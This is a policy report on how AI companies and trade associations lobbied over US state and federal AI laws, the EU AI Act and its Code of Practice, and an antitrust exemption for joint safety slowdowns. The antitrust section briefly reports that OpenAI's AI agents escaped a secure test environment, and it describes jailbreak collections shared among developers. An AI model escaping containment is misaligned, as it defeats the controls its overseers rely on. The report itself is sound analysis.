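| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investor Ron Conway | $100 million at launch; $140 million by August 2026 | $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic and other donors | $50 million planned | About $15 million on one New York primary |
| Meta's groups | Meta | $65 million planned | Not established |
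| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers | $1.65 million in new gifts, October 2026 | $1.2 million against Leading the Future's candidates |

The $140 million figure comes from the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), and the mid-October spending figure from Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Leading the Future then had just over $20 million in the bank. Its spending and cash together came to about $50 million, so the larger totals probably included pledges. Brockman withdrew one $25 million gift after OpenAI staff protested. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put donations from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups at more than $180 million, well above what the groups spent.

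The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network and specified that the money could not go to elections. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to the super PAC that supported Bores. Even if none of that was Anthropic's money, a gift that covers a group's other expenses frees more of its remaining funds for campaigns. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the election effort.

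After the New York race, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. In its largest effort in such a race, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans whom either side supported also lost, and the groups' ads had seldom mentioned AI, so the defeats are better evidence of a bad year for Republicans than of voters' views on preemption.

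### Which legal safety duties were at stake

When the Senate voted on the moratorium in July 2025, no state had a law in force on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. States had other AI rules, including some on deepfakes, and Colorado had passed its 2024 Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI used in important decisions such as hiring. But the moratorium would mainly have affected laws that did not yet exist. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later, and under the Senate's version California would have had to choose between enforcing it and taking the federal money.

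By 2026 there were more state AI rules for a federal law to override. The table compares each proposal with the duties that existed at the time. The entry on California's data laws comes from Your AI Reference (2026), which cites Roll Call's account of a document from Trahan's office.

| Proposal | Existing duties it would have overridden | Later duties it would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, Senate version, June 2025 | Colorado's 2024 Act and other state AI rules, in states that took the money | SB 53, the RAISE Act and Connecticut's SB 5, on the same condition |
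| Executive order, December 2025 | None by itself | None by itself |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | California's rule that developers summarize their training data (AB 2013), and part of a privacy law (AB 1008) | New state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably none | Stricter state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | None that are more protective |

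AB 2013, which xAI had failed to block in court, deals more with data transparency than with safety. The draft would have left the states' frontier safety laws in place, according to the Washington Examiner.

The July bill is harder to interpret because its effect depends heavily on what "new" means. If it means obligations that states adopt after the federal law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive. If it means any obligation beyond what the federal law requires, New York's 72-hour deadline could fall. Even under the first reading, New York's new AI office would probably lose most of its power to tighten the state's reporting rules. The whistleblower protections in California and Connecticut would be safer because they fall outside the bill's three areas.

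The July bill would also have required independent audits nationwide, a requirement that opponents had persuaded California's legislators to drop. Violating its emergency orders would have carried fines far above California's maximum of $1 million. Considering only frontier safety, the bill would therefore probably have given developers more legal duties than they already had, while preventing states from adding others.

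If Congress had suspended California's and New York's AI laws without passing a federal rule to replace them, developers' safety frameworks would have become voluntary promises again.

### After the 2026 elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Before the election, some Democrats had feared that Republicans would push their own bill through in the final weeks of the old Congress (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill but were still far from agreement.

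On November 19 Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act that would make federal standards a minimum for states instead of a maximum. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have since released a draft SAFE AI Act in the House, and Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and Schiff's would require a license before any release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

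The July bill may prove to be the best offer the associations get for some time. Trahan's office published praise for it from nine organizations. CCIA was not among them, though its praise might have had little effect on a bill that never reached the floor.

State action has also made preemption more valuable to developers. On November 18, California published a report commissioned by Governor Newsom that said the state should have the power to order emergency shutdowns and limit AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with legislators on the proposals starting in January. A federal ceiling on state rules, like the one in the July bill, could have blocked some of them.

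Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong frontier AI law early in 2027, partly because lawmakers now have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs. Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members to override him. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the veto gives both parties a reason to settle on lighter rules. The associations' best remaining chance of capping state rules is probably that negotiation, where Trump could demand preemption in exchange for signing the bill.

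## Lobbying on the European Union's AI Act

In the United States, the associations have mostly tried to stop or weaken AI laws before they passed. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties begin on different dates, so in Brussels the associations lobbied over what those duties would mean in practice and when they would start. In 2026 legislators postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by 12 to 16 months, but not the rules on the most capable models. By then, most of the large American developers had signed a code of practice that their associations had criticized.

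### Duties on general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Member governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Every provider of such a model must document it, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for following EU copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

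These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models released before that date, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without explaining how, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* pointed out. Independent experts therefore wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, which should reduce its paperwork, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

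### Lobbying over the Code

The associations lobbied on each draft of the Code. In December 2024 CCIA's European office said the second draft endangered trade secrets and the security of AI models. In March 2025 it said the third draft was still flawed and objected to "burdensome external risk assessments", according to Euronews (2025). Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve European digital associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient".

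Ten associations then signed a joint statement, *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), shortly before the Code was due. The signatories included CCIA Europe, BSA, ITI, DOT Europe, the internet providers' group EuroISPA, and business federations from Denmark, Sweden, Italy and Poland. DigitalEurope, another large technology association in Brussels, did not sign. The ten associations asked the Commission to remove the requirement to involve outsiders in assessing risk, complex rules on notification and reporting, and copyright measures that went further than the Act. They warned that developers might otherwise refuse to sign the Code.

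The objection to outside assessors had some legal basis, because the Act lets developers test their most advanced models internally or externally. A code meant to help companies comply with a law arguably shouldn't take away a choice the law gives them. But a developer that relies only on its own tests has a reason to be lenient, and voluntary codes often ask for more than the legal minimum.

The final Code kept outside evaluation but added exceptions for developers whose model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or who search for a qualified evaluator and find none. CCIA Europe admitted that the safety chapter was more streamlined but still considered it "overly prescriptive". It thought the copyright chapter had become worse, with new complaint procedures and special requirements for search engines. It also argued that "signatories remain at a disadvantage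 compared to non-signatories" (CCIA Europe (2025)).

Some critics thought the drafts asked too little. Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that American technology companies had influenced the Code so much that it might merely legitimize what they already did. The third draft also made it optional for developers to consider risks to fundamental rights. Küsters' view is probably closer to the truth on safety frameworks, because the largest developers had published theirs before the Code existed. The associations' view is probably closer on outside evaluation, which developers had used when it suited them.

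### Which companies signed

The associations could object to the Code together, but each developer had to decide whether to sign. Within days of the Code's publication, OpenAI announced that it would sign. Meta announced on July 18 that it would not. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Google announced in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it would sign, but added that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe.

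By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta, Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

Kaplan's complaint about the Act's scope was almost the same as the one in the ten associations' joint statement, but Meta was the only large American developer of general-purpose models that refused to sign any of the Code. OpenAI and Microsoft, which BSA lists as members, signed the whole Code, as did ITI members Amazon and Google. These companies may well have agreed with the objections and still decided that signing was less work than explaining their compliance to the Commission one question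 at a time. By signing, they accepted the final safety chapter, including its rule on outside evaluation.

xAI's decision is harder to square with the associations' campaign. The company accepted the chapter that would require it to manage catastrophic risks and declined the two that deal with documents and copyright. For xAI, at least, the safety duties were evidently not the obstacle.

None of the associations appears to have commented publicly on the split. CCIA Europe had criticized the Code eight days before Meta refused to sign, without saying whether its members should sign. The Internet Association similarly avoided subjects that divided its members. The associations in Brussels did take a position on the Code, but before their members had to decide whether to sign it.

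The outcome slightly strengthened developers' safety commitments. Signatories to the safety chapter promise the Commission, not only the public, that they will maintain and follow a written safety framework. Meta has made no such promise, though it is still bound by the Act's safety duties.

### The request for a pause

While the experts were finishing the Code, the associations also asked for more time. On June 6, 2025, Poland was preparing to propose a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to other EU governments. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, strongly supported the mechanism and said the Act's obligations were unclear and already penalized small businesses.

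On June 26, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) urged EU leaders to postpone the Act for as long as the necessary standards were missing or late. The request specifically included the rules on general-purpose models, which were due to start five weeks later. European companies went further in a letter quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, asking for a two-year pause on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Mistral was among the companies that wanted the delay, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, but it later signed the Code.

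On July 4, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "there is no stop the clock" and ruled out any pause or grace period, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changing when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have started them only after standards and other support were ready, with December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member governments replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed.

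Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, and the member governments approved it on June 29. It became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

| Duty | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
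| Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose rules | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; December 2, 2026, for those already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
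| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The delay therefore applied almost entirely to high-risk uses. The law firm Steptoe states in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred the duties on general-purpose models. The companies had asked for a two-year delay to both sets of duties, and they got 16 months on the high-risk duties, with only 12 months on some of them. The developers of the most capable models gained little directly, apart from four extra months to mark the output of existing systems.

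The Omnibus removed the Commission's power under the original Act to approve a code of practice through a binding legal act. According to the final text published by the Council of the EU (2026), legislators did this because codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies. The change makes the Code somewhat less likely to become law, which should please the associations that considered it too broad. It also leaves signatories with less legal certainty than they might have hoped for.

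Some smaller changes match the industry's general request for simplification. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI and need only take measures to help them learn. Medium-sized firms face lower maximum fines. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, is now the only supervisor of most chatbots and other systems that a company builds on its own model. As a result, the largest developers avoid answering to many national regulators for these systems.

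The Omnibus was meant to reduce burdens, but the new ban adds a legal safety duty. The ban covers apps designed to undress people in photographs, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

### The case for more time and the replies

The industry's best argument for delay is that the standards, the detailed technical rules for meeting general legal requirements, were late. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, two months after the duties were originally due to begin, according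 to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The Omnibus gives the late standards as a reason for the delay.

The argument is much weaker for general-purpose models. CCIA Europe had a fair complaint in July 2025, when the rules were 23 days from applying and the Commission had still not published its guidelines on who counted as a provider. But once the rules applied, developers had a year before anyone could fine them, so in practice they had the grace period that Regnier said did not exist. They also had the Code. By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, and most of the leading developers were managing without them.

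CCIA Europe said a rushed start to the AI Act would endanger a €3.4 trillion boost to the European economy by 2030, and Google cited a gain of €1.4 trillion a year by 2034. Both figures are estimates of what AI might add to the economy in total. Neither statement included an estimate of how much of that gain the Act would prevent, which the industry would need to support a delay.

A delay also lets more systems avoid the high-risk rules, which apply to systems already on the market only if their makers significantly change the design after the start date. A company that sells hiring software in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Job applicants rejected by an unfair program won't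 benefit much from the eventual standards if employers keep using the old version.

Others think the Omnibus did too little for companies. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. Raposo has a point about timing, since companies will be back where they were in 2025 if the remaining standards are still missing in December 2027. That date is fixed and no longer depends on whether anyone is ready.

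It is hard to say how much the associations contributed to the delay. They had asked for it, and the Omnibus cites consultations with "stakeholders". But Poland, other governments and some members of the European Parliament also wanted it, and the missing standards were a real problem that the Commission could not blame on lobbyists. The Commission rejected the industry's request in July and proposed a delay in November, after the second deadline for standards had also passed. This suggests that the late standards mattered at least as much as the lobbying. The industry got almost nothing on general-purpose models, where it had asked just as firmly but had no comparable excuse for delay.

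### How much the technology industry spends in Brussels

Technology companies and associations spent €151 million lobbying the EU in 2025, 55% more than in 2021, according to a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that Rojas reported. Spending in 2021 was therefore about €97 million. European consumer prices rose a little over 20% in the same period, so the increase after inflation was closer to a quarter.

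The two groups campaign against corporate lobbying, but their total comes from lobbyists' own declarations in the EU Transparency Register. Companies, associations and campaign groups sign up to this public database when they want to meet senior officials or members of Parliament. Each estimates its annual lobbying costs, usually as a range.

The register is an imprecise measure of lobbying on the AI Act. Each declaration covers every subject an organization lobbied on, so the €151 million includes spending on competition, privacy and online content. Organizations estimate their own costs, and officials check only some of the entries. The total may count association dues twice, once when a company declares them as a lobbying cost and again when the association spends them. But it misses work that companies don't consider lobbying, such as commissioning research or sponsoring events. The 55%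 rise is probably more reliable than the total, because most of these flaws were present in both years.

Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies, told Rojas that the AI industry was following the example of oil and tobacco firms but had far more money. The money clearly buys access, in the form of staff who can respond to every draft of a code, but companies did not get the result they wanted most on general-purpose models.

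### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with €10 billion in revenue, 3% would be €300 million, while California's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A developer that breaks its own safety framework therefore risks a much larger fine in the EU than in California if the breach also violates the Act.

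The AI Office has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus promises the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process, so it doesn't guarantee new staff.

The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Both companies had signed the Code. If legislators had granted the two-year pause that European companies requested in 2025, the Act's duties on these developers would not have started until August 2027.

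## The Frontier Model Forum and the request for an antitrust exemption

In Brussels, Washington and the state capitals, AI companies' associations have mostly tried to limit what governments can require. But in 2026 some of the largest developers asked for an antitrust exemption that would let them agree among themselves to slow down. The trade associations largely left that request to the companies, and the Frontier Model Forum, which exists for safety cooperation between rivals, does not lobby. Members of both parties drafted exemptions that would cover a joint slowdown, but none had become law by early December 2026.

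### The Forum and what its members share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, five days after they and three other companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The June 2025 member list does not include SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Apple, the French developer Mistral or any Chinese company.

The Forum's tasks are sharing information, developing best practices and advancing the science of AI safety. Members take their political requests to ITI, TechNet and other associations, or use their own lobbyists. This division probably helps Meta and Anthropic, which disagree on much policy, stay in the Forum.

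The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 covers three categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it. Members can share details of who is attacking and how.
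- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

By February 2026 members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance and build test data on prompts about biology and hacking that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It gave no figures for how much members shared and no example of a model fixed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agreement has achieved. The Forum publishes issue briefs, including one in May 2026 on incident reporting, but considers some of its work too sensitive to release. It planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies,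 and SpaceXAI would be an obvious candidate.

In April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI turned to the Forum for a more commercial purpose, sharing information about attempts to copy American models. A developer can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The American companies worry mostly about Chinese rivals doing this. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it is also a cheaper competitor. Because the companies have both safety and commercial motives, the plan is riskier under antitrust law than exchanging jailbreaks.

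### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department can prosecute violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Private plaintiffs can recover three times the harm they suffered, and can collect all of it from any one conspirator. If a jury found that a one-year slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 a month less to 20 million people, the harm would be $240 million and the judgment $720 million.

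Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se, regardless of whether they did any harm or why the companies made them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, and defendants win most of those cases. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition in a real market, and the companies can answer that it also helped competition and that no milder measure would have worked.

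Even under the rule of reason, however, companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous, as the Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court rejected a defense "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". It added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

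AI developers who want to slow down together make nearly the same argument as the engineers, that the race leads each of them to take risks it would otherwise avoid. A judge who followed the 1978 decision closely might accept all their evidence of danger and still rule against them. The developers would have to argue that the agreement improved competition, for example by producing models that customers trusted enough to buy, which may be true but has little to do with why anyone wants the agreement.

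### Sharing a vulnerability, adopting a test, delaying a release

If OpenAI finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and tells Google, which then fixes its own models, customers get a safer product and the companies haven't agreed to charge more or sell less. A court would almost certainly allow this. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and information about a jailbreak is similar.

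Most of the antitrust risk comes from what else the companies might tell each other. ProMarket, an antitrust publication based at the University of Chicago, warned that an alliance of AI companies sharing sensitive information and best practices risked violating section 1. The Forum's third category carries the most risk, because a company that warns rivals that its unreleased model is unusually good at hacking also reveals how advanced the model is. Under the plan on copying, companies can probably tell one another about suspicious accounts, but if they agreed to cut off a particular customer, that customer could accuse them of a boycott.

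A common safety test is also likely to be lawful, since it helps customers compare products. But companies can misuse safety standards against competitors, as the maker of steel conduit did with the electrical code. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers with ties to an established manufacturer used the society's boiler code to suggest that a newcomer's product was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. AI companies could run a similar risk if they designed a test that only they could afford, then persuaded cloud providers to require it.

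A 2004 law reduced the antitrust risk for some standards bodies. If a body follows open procedures and notifies the government, courts judge its conduct under the rule of reason and can award at most ordinary damages instead of triple. The law does not protect the companies taking part, and the Forum might not qualify because its membership is closed. The safest arrangement is for companies to share a test and then decide separately what to do about the results.

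An agreement to delay is much harder to defend. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised one another not to release a model above a certain level of ability for six months, their customers would get weaker products than competition would have produced. A judge might treat this as a limit on output and condemn it without further inquiry. Courts are reluctant to do that with unfamiliar agreements, so the rule of reason seems more likely, but the 1978 decision would then be an obstacle for the companies.

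Carmakers provide the closest precedents. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and four companies, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The defendants settled without admitting the allegation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. In these cases cooperation had slowed progress on safety or public health, which helps explain why competition authorities distrust rivals that want to slow down for the public's good.

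Any company may pause training on its own without permission. In late September 2026, a headline beside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had escaped a secure test environment. But a company that pauses for long may lose customers to rivals that carry on, and an antitrust exemption is supposed to solve that problem.

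### Membership as evidence of a conspiracy

Companies that conspire rarely put their agreement in writing, so plaintiffs often ask a judge to infer one from how the companies behave. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Court held that similar behavior was not enough because each company could have had its own reasons for it. Judges also generally hold that shared membership in a trade association gives companies a chance to conspire but proves little without other evidence.

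*AstraZeneca v. Mosaic Health* concerns how much a plaintiff needs, beyond similar conduct by competitors, to bring a conspiracy claim. Health clinics accused AstraZeneca and three other makers of diabetes drugs of conspiring to restrict discounts, after all four cut them back within months of one another. A federal appeals court revived the suit in 2025, and AstraZeneca asked the Supreme Court to review that decision.

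Belonging to the Forum becomes riskier the more readily judges infer a conspiracy from association ties and similar conduct. If two members learn through it that models of a certain size can help to make a pathogen, and both postpone a release, a plaintiff could present the warning and the two delays as a conspiracy, even if each member made a sensible decision alone. Members can protect themselves by keeping records of how they decided. They can also share less, but that would defeat the Forum's purpose.

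### Two drafts of an exemption

On June 18, 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an antitrust exemption in an amendment to a long bill before the House Rules Committee. In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a similar bill, S. 5105, whose House counterpart is H.R. 9914. The table compares Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) with Schiff and Banks's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*.

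| Clause | Latta, June 2026 | Schiff and Banks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information or help on security risks | Exempt if in good faith and exclusively for security | Same |
| Delaying or limiting AI | Exempts exchanges of information or help to coordinate a delay | Exempts coordination and agreements to delay |
| Advance written notice of a delay | To the attorney general and the FTC | To the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
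| Burden of proof | On the companies | Same |
| Notices open to the public | No | No |
| Who in government can seek an injunction | Attorney general or FTC | Attorney general |
| When the government can overcome the exemption | It determines that companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition | Companies fail to prove their case, or the attorney general shows that the delay would probably increase the risks overall |
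| Private lawsuits over conduct that is not exempt | Allowed | Allowed |

Both drafts cover delays to training and testing as well as to releases. They apply to weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, AI that improves itself in dangerous ways, theft or misuse by hostile countries, and unauthorized access. Neither would protect companies that slowed down together over job losses or copyright. Both would protect the April plan on copying, at least where a hostile country was behind the copying.

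The July bill gives companies more security than Latta's text. Latta's text exempts exchanges made to coordinate a delay, but leaves some doubt about whether the resulting agreement is exempt, while Schiff and Banks exempt the agreement expressly. Under Latta's text, companies also lose the exemption if the attorney general or the FTC determines that they are unreasonably harming competition. Since any joint delay harms competition to some degree, officials who disliked the delay could end the protection after companies had relied on it. Under the July bill, the government could not stop a genuine safety delay just because it hurt competition. It would have to show that the delay made the world less safe, for example by letting a Chinese developer take the lead.

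Neither draft requires companies to get approval. They would only have to send a notice before they began, and there is no waiting period or limit on how long a delay could last. The public would not see the notices. Both drafts forbid price-fixing, market division and boycotts under the clause on sharing information, but do not repeat the ban for delays. The requirement that a delay serve security exclusively would probably rule out most abuses, but the drafts define "exclusive" loosely enough to allow an "insubstantial part" for other purposes.

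The protection is also weaker than the word "exemption" suggests, because companies would have to raise it as a defense after someone sued them and prove their good faith. They might have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before the protection applied.

Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in mid-September that they had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The headline is in the past tense, so the exemption had probably been dropped by then. Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

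### The statements of September 12

The request had drawn little public attention before September. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In early September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity.

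The leaders of four rival AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on Saturday, September 12, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. arguing that developers must pace their work. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details "need working through".

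Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to frontier companies, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei also wanted the leading companies to agree, with the help of democratic governments, on common safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

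On antitrust, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Both draft bills go much further, since they would cover a delay in training. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting to reassure the public. The two executives were partly talking about different things, because each company can let in evaluators on its own, but without legal protection companies cannot easily agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

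### Reactions in Washington and a lawsuit

Officials were mostly hostile to the request. On September 15 FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and asked why the companies wanted rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Republican senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", Law360 reported, an accusation that the leading companies wanted to keep rivals out.

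David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. The dare is a reasonable test of whether a company is sincere but a poor test of whether it needs an antitrust exemption, because a developer that sincerely wants a joint slowdown may still refuse to slow down alone.

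On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely through the statements of September 12, and that slower progress would reduce the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for an antitrust exemption, and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects such requests.

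The plaintiffs have an unusually public record, because Amodei proposed cooperation and three competitors endorsed the proposal the same day. But none of the statements named a date, a model or a limit, so the companies can say that they agreed on an opinion and made no deal. The plaintiffs also trace the coordination to a July statement by senior employees that mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement asked the government to act, so it is weak evidence of a private agreement. The plaintiffs will also need to show that an agreement slowed progress, rather than a safety problem at one company.

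The draft exemptions would not protect the defendants even if Congress passed one now, because they require advance notice to the government and nobody gave it. The lawsuit strengthens the argument for an exemption by showing that public talk of a joint slowdown can lead to a class action within a week.

### What the trade associations did

The AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators themselves, and no trade association appears to have publicly endorsed or opposed the exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce came closest to taking part. For *AI & Antitrust*, published on November 17, 2026, it asked a group of antitrust experts whether AI companies needed special protection and printed their answers without names. Most opposed an exemption, and the Chamber did not take a position of its own.

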